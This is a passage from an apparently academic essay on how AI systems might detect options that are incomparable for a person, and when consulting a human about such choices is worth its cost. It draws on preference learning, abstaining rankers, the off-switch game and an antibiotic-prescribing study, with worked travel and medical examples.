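The argument is sound for a system with a single score, but the limit comes from the single score, not from optimisation. A system can use ordinary optimisation to find the permissible weight most favourable to Barcelona and the one least favourable. For the traveller, Barcelona is ahead by €50 at the first weight and behind by €30 at the second, so the trips are incomparable. Wang's own proposed solution also consists of several scoring functions that each pick an optimum, and he accepts that the Identification Problem may be solvable.

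Language models complicate Wang's claim that all current agents have the problem. A model can describe the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is predicting text, not weighing its own objectives, and that predicting how people would label a choice is different from deliberating about it. This difference matters less for deferral, because a system that could reliably predict which options people find incomparable could send those choices to them without deliberating.

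His practical objection to this approach is harder to answer. Records of what people chose rarely show whether they had a preference or just picked something, so a system needs another source of information about incomparability.

### A set of permissible weights

Wang's proposed detector gets this information from the weights. It applies a unanimity test to several scoring functions, each with a different permissible set of weights. If all the functions score the same option highest, the system prefers that option. If they all give a tie, the system is indifferent. If they disagree about which option is best, it classifies the options as incomparable. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings, which one person can hold all at once, to members of a jury.

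A system for the traveller needs only two functions, one at each end of her range. The table shows what happens as the price of Lisbon falls.

| Discount on Lisbon | Barcelona's advantage at €30 a point | Barcelona's advantage at €50 a point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −€30 | €50 | Incomparable |
| €20 | −€50 | €30 | Incomparable |
| €60 | −€90 | −€10 | Lisbon is better |

The €20 discount leaves the disagreement in place, as the small improvement test requires. The system needs to check only the two ends because the advantage changes in a straight line between them. With more objectives, it has to check the corners of a larger set. Checking a few functions chosen at random could miss the disagreement. For example, functions at €40, €45 and €50 a point would all rank Barcelona first.

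The detector needs people to list their objectives, score the options and state which weights they accept. The last step is the hardest, because the traveller would have to say that a point of architecture could never be worth less than €30 or more than €50 to her, and small errors in these limits change the result. If her true lower limit is €38, the four points are worth at least €152, so Barcelona is better and the system has wrongly classed the trips as incomparable. The limits are also sharper than most people's values, since a €49 discount leaves the trips incomparable and a €51 discount makes Lisbon better.

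Scoring functions can also disagree because of ordinary uncertainty. If a designer trains each function on a different sample of past bookings, the functions will learn somewhat different weights even for a traveller who has one exact rate. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which also considers many possible weights but assumes that one of them is correct, although the two calculations can be nearly the same. A disagreement is evidence of incomparability only if every function represents a trade-off that the person would accept.

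Wang proposes the detector but has not built it. He expects it to be slower and need more computation than a single score, which would matter for a car that has to choose a path many times a second.

### Learning from four answers

A system can also learn about incomparability by asking people directly. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares two examples of behaviour, such as two ways of driving a route, and the system infers scores that explain her answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that she always prefers one example. If the examples have scores *u* and *v*, the model gives the probability that she picks the first as exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*v*)). When people can't choose, researchers commonly discard the comparison as an error.

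*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) keeps these comparisons and lets the person give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It cites Aumann's 1962 argument that forcing someone to decide when she can't itself violates her rationality.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each option a separate score on each of *d* objectives. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the first option's scores minus the second's. Each answer then gets a strength:

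- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ × √*d* × (standard deviation of the differences) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four. The numbers α and β describe how readily the person gives the answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. The standard deviation is zero when the first option is better by the same amount on every objective, and grows as the differences spread out. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the formula becomes Davidson's 1970 model for comparisons with ties.

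With two objectives, the strength of "incomparable" is γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β. The table applies the formula to the two cities, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The differences are in arbitrary units, and a positive one favours Lisbon.

| Difference on price | Difference on architecture | Lisbon is better | Barcelona is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
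| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 1 | −1 | 15% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 8 | −1 | 55% | 0% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, neither city dominates, but "Lisbon is better" is the most likely answer, so the model does not treat every pair without dominance as incomparable. At these settings, a preference is more likely than incomparability when the larger advantage is more than about 5.8 times the disadvantage. A unanimity test would have the same threshold if it allowed either objective to count up to about 5.8 times as much as the other. In effect, the system learns the range of permissible weights from people's answers, so nobody has to specify it.

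γ has to stay within limits. If γ were 1 and Lisbon were better by 4 on price and equal on architecture, the model would give "incomparable" a probability of 62%, even though Lisbon dominates. The error occurs because the standard deviation measures how far apart the differences are, whether or not they have opposite signs. With two objectives, any γ between 0 and 0.71 avoids this error. With three, γ must be between 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value both avoids the error and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer in every extreme conflict.

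Drago and colleagues also prove that any model of this kind is hard to train. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer that the person gave, and this loss isn't convex. A convex loss would be easy to minimise because it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the minimum. In the table's example, the loss for the answer "incomparable" is 0.25 both when the differences are 4 and −4 and when they are −4 and 4. Halfway between, where both differences are zero, the loss is 1.74, far above the line.

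No formula can give a reasonable model a convex loss. Such a model must make "incomparable" the most likely answer at both extremes of a conflict and "equally good" the most likely when there is no difference. A convex loss that levels off at both ends of the line between the extremes has to be constant along it. Drago and colleagues show that this would keep the probability of "incomparable" the same along the line, and then the probabilities of the two preferences, so "equally good" could not become the most likely answer in the middle. The result holds for two or more objectives.

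Training may therefore stop short of the best solution. The guarantee for such a solution includes an error term that is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they leave the three-objective case open.

The answers also don't fully identify the objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't show which is which, or how strongly the two conflict relative to γ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. This is a serious problem for a system that has to optimise the objectives, but not for one that only has to detect incomparability, since all these sets predict the same answers.

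The detector requires the number of objectives as an input, and it also relies on people using the four answers correctly. Drago and colleagues define "incomparable" as the answer to give when none of the other three holds. They note that people may also give it because the information is incomplete or the question is ambiguous, but they model only conflict between objectives. If a traveller answers "incomparable" because she hasn't seen the fares, the system will learn to treat missing information as a conflict between objectives.

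Wang doubts that most people can distinguish incomparability, indifference and uncertainty without careful explanation. Trained experts might do better, but a small group would not represent the public. Drago and colleagues cite mixed experimental evidence. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, which suggests that a refusal to choose carries information. Dhar found in 1997 that people also put off decisions more often when the options are similarly attractive, which is closer to indifference.

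When someone has no preference between two options, a designer could avoid the word "incomparable" by asking whether a small discount on one option would settle the choice, and whether any missing fact would. If the answer to both is no, indifference and uncertainty are unlikely explanations. This takes up to three questions per comparison instead of one.

### Rankers that abstain

Some ranking systems already use the word "incomparable" to express uncertainty rather than actual incomparability. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, study systems that rank a fixed set of labels for each case, such as a list of destinations for each traveller. If the system's confidence about which of two labels comes first is too low, it may leave them unordered and declare them incomparable.

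An earlier method, which Cheng and Hüllermeier set out to improve, trains several rankers and counts their votes. The system puts one label above another only if the share of votes for that order exceeds a threshold. This can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three rankers. The first ranks Lisbon above Barcelona above Porto, the second ranks Barcelona above Porto above Lisbon, and the third ranks Porto above Lisbon above Barcelona. Two-thirds put Lisbon above Barcelona, two-thirds put Barcelona above Porto, and two-thirds put Porto above Lisbon. With a threshold of one half, the system would accept all three orders, which form a cycle. The method therefore searches for a threshold high enough to remove all cycles.

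Cheng and Hüllermeier avoid cycles by estimating a probability for every complete ranking. In one version, each label has a strength, and the chance that one label ranks above another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Suppose the strengths are 6 for Lisbon, 4 for Barcelona and 1 for Porto. Lisbon then has a 60% chance of ranking above Barcelona and an 86% chance of ranking above Porto, while Barcelona has an 80% chance of ranking above Porto. With a threshold of 70%, the system ranks Lisbon and Barcelona above Porto and treats them as incomparable with each other. Cheng and Hüllermeier prove that in this version any threshold of 50% or more gives a consistent partial order.

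In this example, "incomparable" means only that the 60% probability is below the 70% threshold. Cheng and Hüllermeier assume that every case has a true and complete ranking, so one of the two cities really does come first. If further records changed the strengths to 8 and 2, the probability would rise to 80% and the cities would become comparable. Lowering the threshold to 55% would also make them comparable, without any change in the traveller or the cities.

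If the older voting method accepts only unanimous votes, it performs almost the same calculation as Wang's detector, but the voters in the two methods disagree for different reasons. Wang's scoring functions disagree because the person's values permit several trade-offs, while the rankers disagree because each has learned a different estimate of a single true order. The output alone does not show which kind of disagreement produced it.

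*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, BALToR, and states explicitly that it detects uncertainty. BALToR starts from a finished ranker and lets it abstain on a fixed share of pairs, which then go to a human or another model. For each pair, it estimates the probabilities that the first item is better, that the second is better and that they tie. In its basic form, it abstains on the pairs where the largest of these probabilities is lowest.

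Ferrara and colleagues tested it on four collections of search results. Assessors had graded how relevant each document was to a query, so any two documents for the same query were either ordered or tied, never incomparable. As the system abstained on more pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose, while abstaining at random made no difference.

Entropy was an unreliable measure even of this ordinary uncertainty. On all four collections, abstaining on the pairs with the highest entropy was worse than abstaining at random when the probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Entropy and the chance of error can rank pairs differently when there are three possible answers. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% have a higher entropy, 1.37 bits, but a lower chance of error, 40%.

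Rankers that abstain require less from people than the other detectors do, because they can be trained on ordinary comparisons. They will detect some incomparable pairs, because people without a preference may split evenly between the options and leave the system unsure. But they will also abstain on pairs that one more fact would settle, and they will confidently rank an incomparable pair if most people happened to pick the same option. Ferrara and colleagues assume that the human who receives a deferred pair can resolve it correctly. If the pair is Lisbon and Barcelona, she can't tell from the abstention whether the system lacks a fact she could supply or whether neither city is better.

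## What a human answer is worth when neither option is better

Even if a system could reliably detect that two trips are incomparable for a traveller, it would still need a reason to consult her, because each consultation has a cost. In learning to defer, the usual reason is that the expert is more likely to be right than the model. When neither trip is the right answer, consulting her has to be worth the fee for some other reason.

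### The deferral loss without a correct answer

The deferral loss consists of the system's error, the expert's error and the consultation fee. An error is a departure from the correct answer, so both errors are undefined when there is no correct answer. A designer can still put numbers into the formula, but the result depends on an arbitrary convention.

For the same traveller and the same two cities, the value of deferring depends on which answer counts as correct. If any permissible choice counts, the model's and the expert's chances of error, *m* and *e*, are both zero, and deferring is never worth a fee. If the traveller's own choice counts, and she picks Lisbon and Barcelona equally often, no model can predict her choice more than half the time, so *m* is 0.50. She can't disagree with herself, so *e* is zero, and the system defers at any fee below 0.50. But if the choice she made last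 month counts and she picks afresh today, she will disagree with her earlier choice half the time, so *m* and *e* are both 0.50 and the system never defers.

A designer could instead record what each option gives up, in euros and in points of architecture. These losses are well defined, but combining them into one number requires an exchange rate between euros and points, and any rate from €30 to €50 a point fits the traveller's values.

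The fee raises the same difficulty, because there is no error to measure it against. A fee in euros can be added to the price of the trip. A fee in something else, such as 20 minutes of the traveller's time, needs an exchange rate with each objective. Exact rates would also fix the rate between the objectives, and so settle the choice unintentionally. If 20 minutes are worth €8 and also worth 0.2 points of architecture, then a point is worth €40, which makes Barcelona better by €10. To avoid this, the designer has to allow a range of exchange rates for the fee as well.

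### Acting, doing nothing or asking

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a game in which the value of asking can be measured without using the idea of an error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game in 2017. Its two players are a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for her, but it has to estimate her utility from her past choices.

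The game starts from a status quo, and the robot has found a new act that might be better. It can carry out the new act, do nothing, or defer. If it defers, the human either lets it carry out the new act or switches it off, which leaves the status quo in place.

Suppose the traveller has already booked Barcelona and can cancel without charge, and the system finds the trip to Lisbon. Assume for now that she values a point of architecture at one exact rate, so one trip really is better for her. The table shows the average gain from each action over keeping Barcelona, before any fee is subtracted.

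| Her rate, as far as the system knows | Her answers | Keep Barcelona | Book Lisbon | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly €40 | Always right | €0 | −€10 | €0 |
| Exactly €40 | Wrong 10% of the time | €0 | −€10 | −€1 |
| Anywhere from €30 to €50 | Always right | €0 | −€10 | €5.60 |
| Anywhere from €30 to €50 | Wrong 10% of the time | €0 | −€10 | €3.50 |

Asking her is valuable in the third row because she will choose the better city whatever her rate is, while the system, without knowing her rate, has to make the same choice in every case. When the system already knows her rate, her answer can't improve on the system's choice, and any mistake she makes lowers the result.

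Benavoli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is always at least as good as the other two actions. If she sometimes makes mistakes, deferring can be optimal only if the robot is uncertain about her utility. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that relied on a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three other robots that approximated the remaining uncertainty in different ways sometimes deferred, and their decisions were fairly similar.

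They then add a cost for each message, set as a share of the utility of the status quo. With this cost, a robot with no uncertainty should never defer, even if the human never makes mistakes. In the first row of the table, asking returns the trip to Barcelona minus the fee, which is worse than keeping the trip without asking. In the third row, asking is worthwhile if the fee is at most €5.60. This is another form of the ordinary deferral rule, which compares the expected gain from her answer with the fee.

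Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise messages to the robot. She can follow this advice if the penalty is just a number a designer chose, but if it represents the time she spends answering, setting it to zero only leaves that time uncounted.

### A human with several utilities

Benavoli and colleagues state the result about message costs only for a human with a single utility. They treat incomparability separately, by giving the human several utilities that can disagree. For the traveller, architecture could be worth €30 a point under one utility and €50 under another. The new act is better only if it dominates the status quo, with utilities in place of objectives. Otherwise, Benavoli and colleagues assume she keeps the status quo.

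Without a message cost, the reported results are much the same as for a single utility. Deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never dominated, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain about her utilities, deferring is always dominated.

The second claim fails when the options are incomparable. Lisbon is €30 better than Barcelona at the lower rate and €50 worse at the higher one. If the traveller mistakenly approves Lisbon half the time, the average result of asking her is €15 better than Barcelona at the lower rate and €25 worse at the higher one. This average beats Barcelona at the lower rate and Lisbon at the higher one, so neither city dominates it.

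The first claim can also fail when the system is uncertain. Suppose a travel package is equally likely to be €90 cheaper than Barcelona and score two points lower on architecture, or to be €70 more expensive and score two points higher. The traveller can find out which, but the system can't. The package is incomparable with Barcelona in both cases, so if the system asks, she keeps Barcelona. Booking the package without asking saves €10 on average with no average loss in architecture, so it dominates asking in expected value. The proof applies the single-utility argument to each utility in turn, but this works only if her answer returns a trip that is better by both utilities, and no such trip exists when the utilities disagree.

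The claim holds in the simplest case, where the system knows that the two trips are incomparable and the traveller makes no mistakes. If the system asks, the traveller chooses Barcelona, which Lisbon doesn't dominate.

### Adding a fee to an incomparable choice

The following derivation combines several utilities with a message cost, which the paper does not do. It uses the paper's assumption that the human keeps the status quo when the options are incomparable. Suppose a consultation costs €2 and the system knows the traveller's range of permissible weights.

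| Action | Gain at €30 a point | Gain at €50 a point |
|---|---|---|
| Book Lisbon | €30 | −€50 |
| Keep Barcelona | €0 | €0 |
| Ask her | −€2 | −€2 |

Because the trips are incomparable, she keeps Barcelona, so asking leaves the status quo minus the fee. Doing nothing leaves the same status quo without the fee, so it dominates asking. This holds for any size of fee and any exchange rate between the fee and the objectives, as long as the fee makes the outcome worse by at least one utility and better by none.

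Asking can become worthwhile again when the system is unsure whether the trips are incomparable. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the traveller's range is really €25 to €35. Lisbon would then be better by €50 at the lower end and €10 at the upper end, and she would choose it. After subtracting the €2 cost of asking, the average gain is 0.25 × €50 − €2 = €10.50 at the lower end and 0.25 × €10 − €2 = €0.50 at the upper end. This gain comes entirely from the chance that the trips are comparable, so a system gains less from asking as it gets better at detecting incomparability, and one that detected it perfectly would gain nothing in this way.

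The conclusion doesn't depend on her keeping the status quo. Doing nothing may not be possible, since a donated liver has to go to someone and a car has to take some path. Suppose the traveller picks Lisbon at random half the time. Asking her then gains an average of €13 at the lower rate and −€27 at the higher one. A system that tossed a coin itself would get €15 and −€25, which is better under both utilities. If the system doesn't know how often she picks Lisbon, it can pick Lisbon with its best estimate of that probability and get the same expected result as asking, without the fee.

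Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a human with a single utility who can't distinguish two acts because they are almost equally good. They represent her answer as both acts at once, with a small penalty for imprecision. If the robot knows her utility, deferring such a choice to her is always dominated.

These calculations assume that only the chosen trip matters and that consulting the traveller doesn't change her preferences. Without those assumptions, her answer could still be worth a fee.

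### Forming a preference by deliberating

People can sometimes make a hard choice easier by thinking about what they care about, even if they learn no new facts about the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends this view, and Wang agrees with her on this. He calls it resolving the choice, as opposed to arbitrarily picking an option. If Sartre's student had resolved his choice and joined the Free French, he would have changed his own priorities and, in a sense, remade himself. He would also have had a reason to join, which a coin toss would not have given him.

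A system can't copy this kind of answer in advance, because the preference doesn't exist until the person has deliberated. But the answer's value is hard to determine. Suppose the traveller would settle on a rate between €30 and €50 a point, with every rate equally likely. Judged by the rate she settles on, asking her is worth €5.60 more on average than keeping Barcelona, the same as if the system had been uncertain about a rate she already had. But if the system had kept Barcelona without asking, she might never have deliberated, and then she would have had no preference for Lisbon left unsatisfied. The €5.60 is therefore a gain only if she would have formed the preference anyway; otherwise, the value of asking has to come from forming the preference.

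Wang thinks this depends on how serious the choice is. He considers an arbitrary pick entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often unfitting for a choice like the student's. On this view, incomparability alone does not justify a consultation.

The person may also answer without deliberating. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people who have to choose often construct reasons to resolve the conflict and to justify the choice to themselves and others. Someone may form a real preference by constructing reasons, or may construct them afterwards to explain an arbitrary choice. The system records the same answer either way, so it can't tell from the answer whether the consultation achieved anything.

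The person who deliberates also has to be the right one. A doctor who thinks carefully about whether a patient should have a longer life or an easier one will form her own preference, but the patient will live with the result. Learning to defer selects experts by their accuracy, which doesn't identify whose preference should count.

### Authority and responsibility

Another possible reason to defer is that people have the right to make some trade-offs themselves, whichever option they choose. Wang mentions the view that people should keep this right even if AI agents become able to exercise it well. On this view, consulting a person can be worth the cost even when the system could have reached the same outcome alone.

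People can often exercise their authority over a trade-off in advance. One policy for distributing livers ranks candidates by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Once policymakers have chosen the penalty, an algorithm can rank the candidates for every liver without asking anyone. Because the policymakers have already made the trade-off, consulting them about each liver would add little to their authority. The argument for asking case by case is stronger when a choice involves objectives the policymakers did not consider, or when it belongs to one person, such as a patient who never agreed to the rule.

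Deferring may also ensure that someone is answerable for the choice. Wang argues that picking at random partly releases an agent from accountability, because it cuts the causal link between the agent's internal states and its actions. He adds that most philosophers seem sceptical of holding AI agents accountable at all. Deferring to a human would avoid that problem, but Wang's argument still applies if, for example, a doctor decides by tossing a coin. Her link to the result is then as weak as the system's would have been. Deferring for the sake of responsibility therefore works only if the human has the time and information to make up her mind. Otherwise, it may only provide someone to blame. The organisation that decided to let the system pick can also answer for that decision.

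Records of past cases can show how often an expert is right, but not how much her authority or responsibility is worth. Someone has to judge that value separately before comparing it with the fee for consulting her.

### Asking, picking or resolving

Wang lists three ways to handle a choice that a system has identified as hard. The system can defer to a human, pick an option arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by changing its own objectives.

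Chang favours keeping a human involved. Wang objects that this is not always feasible, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to a person would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. He has similar doubts about algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses.

An arbitrary pick is faster than asking a person and avoids the fee, and a random one may also be fairer. It is the natural choice when only the outcome matters, because neither option is a mistake. But a series of arbitrary picks can leave the traveller worse off. A system might exchange the €750 trip to Barcelona for the €600 trip to Lisbon, and later exchange Lisbon for the same trip to Barcelona at €770. Each exchange is between incomparable trips, yet the traveller ends up paying €20 more for the trip she had at the start. To prevent this, the system has to remember the options it has given up. A traveller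 who had formed a preference would not have made both exchanges.

To resolve the choice itself, an AI would need to be able to revise its own priorities as people do. Wang says that no known technology allows this, because systems that modify their own goals still do so within frameworks that people designed. Such agents might also develop goals that conflict with ours, and their decisions could become harder to explain. He does not reach an overall verdict, but he sees a reason to develop them only if neither a human decision nor an arbitrary pick is suitable in some cases. An example would be a choice that is too serious for a coin toss but must be made before a person could decide, though the urgency would also leave the AI less time to deliberate.

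### People who put off the choice

A person asked to make a hard choice may not make it. Tversky and Shafir (1992) report in *Choice under Conflict* that people can become more likely to put off a decision, look for other options or take the default when they are given more or better options. This conflicts with the theory that people give each option a value and choose the one with the highest, because an extra option can't make the best one worse.

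*Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou, 2026) describes a 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir in which some doctors were willing to prescribe a drug when it was the only one available, but prescribed nothing when a second drug was also available. The paper also cites patients who struggled to choose between recommended treatments and delayed the decision, which often harmed their health.

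Delay doesn't always indicate incomparability. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) describes a study in which people imagined finding a popular Sony CD player on sale for $99. It was the only player on offer, yet 34% said they would wait and do more research. People also delay when options are similarly attractive, but in Dhar's experiments this effect was weaker if they had first practised trading the options off against money. Practice might help people discover a trade-off rate they already have or form a new one, so the result fits both uncertainty and incomparability.

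Gerasimou proposes a formula for how often people put off a choice. Each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is

(its value / total value of all the options)^*p*,

where *p* is at least 1. The remaining probability is the chance that the person puts off the choice. When *p* is 1, she always chooses. When *p* is 2, she behaves as if she compared the options twice and chose one only if it won both times. The table uses a *p* of 2.

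| Values of the two options | Chooses the first | Chooses the second | Puts off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 12 and 10 | 29.8% | 20.7% | 49.6% |
| 20 and 10 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 90 and 10 | 81.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |

Delay is most likely when the options have equal values. Adding options can make delay more or less likely, depending on how good they are. In Gerasimou's example, someone with options worth 10 and 0.1 puts off the choice 2% of the time. Adding an option worth 9.9 raises this to 50%, and then adding one worth 100 lowers it to 29%.

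Gerasimou tested the model on a survey by Bhatia and Mullett, in which people chose between films or put off the choice. With people's ratings of the films as the values, the model often fitted their choices better than standard models did. To separate the difficulty of choosing from other reasons for delay, Gerasimou assumes that nobody puts off a choice when there is only one option. In the CD-player study, however, 34% of people did.

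If the model is right, a system can't use delay to detect incomparability. Every option in the model has a value on a single scale, so no two options are incomparable. Yet improving one of two equal options by 20% lowers the chance of delay only from 50.0% to 49.6%. A designer who ran this as a small improvement test, and counted continued delay as a failure, would wrongly conclude that the original options were incomparable.

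Delay also affects what a consultation is worth. If the traveller is deliberating, she may need the time to reach a real preference. If she is only avoiding the choice, the system has paid the fee and still has no decision. A deadline would get an answer, but she might not believe in it.

### Forced choices in the training data

Answers that people give because they have to choose can also mislead a system that learns from them. Benavoli and colleagues model a human with two utilities who has to choose between incomparable options. Each time, she combines her utilities with slightly different weights and picks the option with the higher total. The chance that she picks the first option is approximately

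Φ(average advantage / (τ × difference between the two advantages)).

Each advantage is how much better the first option is according to one of the two utilities, and the average combines them using her typical weights. The number τ measures how much the weights vary, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose the traveller's rate averages €40 a point with a standard deviation of €2, which corresponds to a τ of 0.1. She has to choose a city each time.

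| Discount on Lisbon | Lisbon's advantage at €30 a point | Lisbon's advantage at €50 a point | Chance that she picks Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €30 | −€50 | 11% |
| €20 | €50 | −€30 | 89% |
| €60 | €90 | €10 | Nearly 100% |

The trips are incomparable in the first two rows, but her choices look like those of someone who has an exact rate of €40 and sometimes makes mistakes. A system that learns a single utility from these records will treat the 11% in the first row as errors. It will also conclude that a €20 discount makes Lisbon better, although the traveller would still have reported no preference if she had been allowed to.

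The error also affects when the system defers. If the system is certain that her rate is €40, it calculates that keeping Barcelona is best and that asking her about the undiscounted trip would lose 0.11 × €10 = €1.10 on average, even without a fee, so it will never ask. In the deferral loss, the forced choices have given her a positive *e* even though she made no errors.

When a system defers a choice between incomparable options and requires an answer, the traveller may pick one arbitrarily. If the system saves that pick, say "Barcelona", as the correct answer, the next round of training will treat it as a fact about the traveller. Records of choices rarely show whether someone preferred an option or picked it arbitrarily, and Wang adds that the person may have formed the preference by deliberating. Only preferences are worth learning, whether old or newly formed, but the system will learn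 the arbitrary picks as well.

The problem extends to language models, which developers commonly train by showing people two of a model's answers and asking which is better. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start when people have no way to say that the answers are incomparable. The harm depends on how many pairs are incomparable, which they did not measure. Their result is less damaging for a system that tracks its uncertainty, because it may still defer to someone who appears to make mistakes.

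The researchers propose letting people say that options are incomparable and learning several utilities from their answers. In an artificial example with two utilities, a system learned from 100 choices among 60 options, in which a simulated person could keep more than one option, and recovered both utilities well enough to reproduce the choices. Several utilities are harder to estimate than one, and the researchers expect the extra uncertainty to make the robot defer more often.

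## Deferral rules for incomparable options and the load they create

A system that asks people about incomparable options needs a rule for when to ask, and the rule must not require more time than those people have. The closest existing example is a system that chooses antibiotics.

### An antibiotic system with fixed weights

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, studied women with urinary tract infections. Doctors have to prescribe immediately, but the laboratory needs several days to identify which drugs work. Second-line antibiotics, which kill a wide range of bacteria, are more likely to work. But overusing them makes resistant bacteria more common in the population, so doctors have a reason to choose a narrower first-line drug.

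The researchers used records of 15,806 samples from two Boston hospitals. Laboratories had tested every sample against all four drugs in the study, so the records showed how each choice would have turned out. The system gives each drug a score of

ω × (1 if it works, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is first-line, otherwise 0).

With ω at 0.92, a first-line drug scores 1 if it works and 0.08 if it fails, while a second-line drug scores 0.92 if it works and 0 if it fails. The system therefore ranks a second-line drug higher only when it is at least 8.7 percentage points more likely to work.

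Deferring is a fifth action, which gets the score of the drug the doctor actually prescribed plus a bonus, λ. This bonus is a negative consultation cost, so raising it favors deferring. The researchers wanted the system to step in only where doctors were likely to choose badly, because doctors who receive too many computer alerts start to ignore them. They kept ω at 0.92 and tried bonuses from 0 to 0.10.

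The table shows the system's improvement over the doctors' archived prescriptions, in percentage points. The last two columns multiply that improvement by the share of patients the system did not defer.

| Share deferred | Fewer ineffective drugs, kept patients | Less second-line use, kept patients | Fewer ineffective drugs, all patients | Less second-line use, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
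| 45% | 2.0 | 20 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 85% | 3.1 | 29 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Deferring more often made each of the system's decisions more useful but lowered the total benefit. A large bonus for deferring can also outweigh one of the objectives. Suppose the system is certain that a first-line drug will work, and that the doctor will prescribe a second-line drug that also works. Prescribing the first-line drug scores 1, but deferring with a bonus of 0.10 scores 0.92 + 0.10 = 1.02, so the system defers and the doctor prescribes a second-line drug unnecessarily.

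Fixing ω removes incomparability, because every drug gets a single number. In another part of the study ω was 0.88, and at that weight a second-line drug needs an advantage of 13.6 points. Suppose a doctor considers both weights permissible, and a second-line drug is 10 points more likely to work for a certain patient. The second-line drug is better at 0.92 and the first-line drug is better at 0.88, so the two are incomparable for this doctor. A system with ω fixed at 0.92 picks the second-line drug or defers, depending on how well it expects the doctor to score at that weight. It never defers on the grounds that more than one weight is permissible.

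Boominathan and colleagues leave the choice of weight to people differently, by training a set of policies with different trade-offs and letting users pick one. One policy lowered the share of ineffective prescriptions from the doctors' 11.9% to 8.9% and the use of second-line drugs from 33.6% to 30.4%. Another lowered ineffective prescriptions to 10.7% and second-line use to 0.9%. Choosing the first over the second means accepting about 16 extra second-line prescriptions for each ineffective one it prevents.

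### Four rules for one choice

An example shows how much the decision to defer depends on what a designer assumes about values. On a scale from 0 to 1, option A scores 0.8 on the first objective and 0.3 on the second, while option B scores 0.4 and 0.7. The person's permissible weights for the first objective range from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on the second. Asking her costs 0.05 on the same scale.

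| Weight on the first objective | Score of A | Score of B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The permissible weights disagree about which option is better, so a unanimity test classes A and B as incomparable.

A system with fixed equal weights scores the options as equally good and never consults an expert about them. With a weight of 0.51, it would score A higher by 0.008 and still not consult one.

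A system can instead treat the weight as unknown, with every value from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely (a uniform prior). The expected value of information is the average score if it learns the weight before choosing, minus the average score of its best choice now. Suppose that choice is A. B scores higher for half of the possible weights, by 0.04 on average, so learning the weight is worth 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. This is less than the fee, so the system doesn't ask.

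In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out that this value equals the expected regret of acting now. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option once the weight is known. A question that reveals less than the exact weight can be worth less. For example, asking only whether the weight is above 0.55 is worth 0.015.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into agents based on language models. For each question it might ask, the agent considers the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and subtracts the cost of asking. In one test, the agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered four kinds of task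 and several costs of asking. However, each user in the flight test had one exact set of preferences, so the test contained no incomparable flights.

People do not follow the rule precisely. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed 118 participants situations such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Going from one cabinet to two raised the rated likelihood of asking for clarification by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet made no clear difference. Making the consequences of a mistake worse also raised the rating, but by much less.

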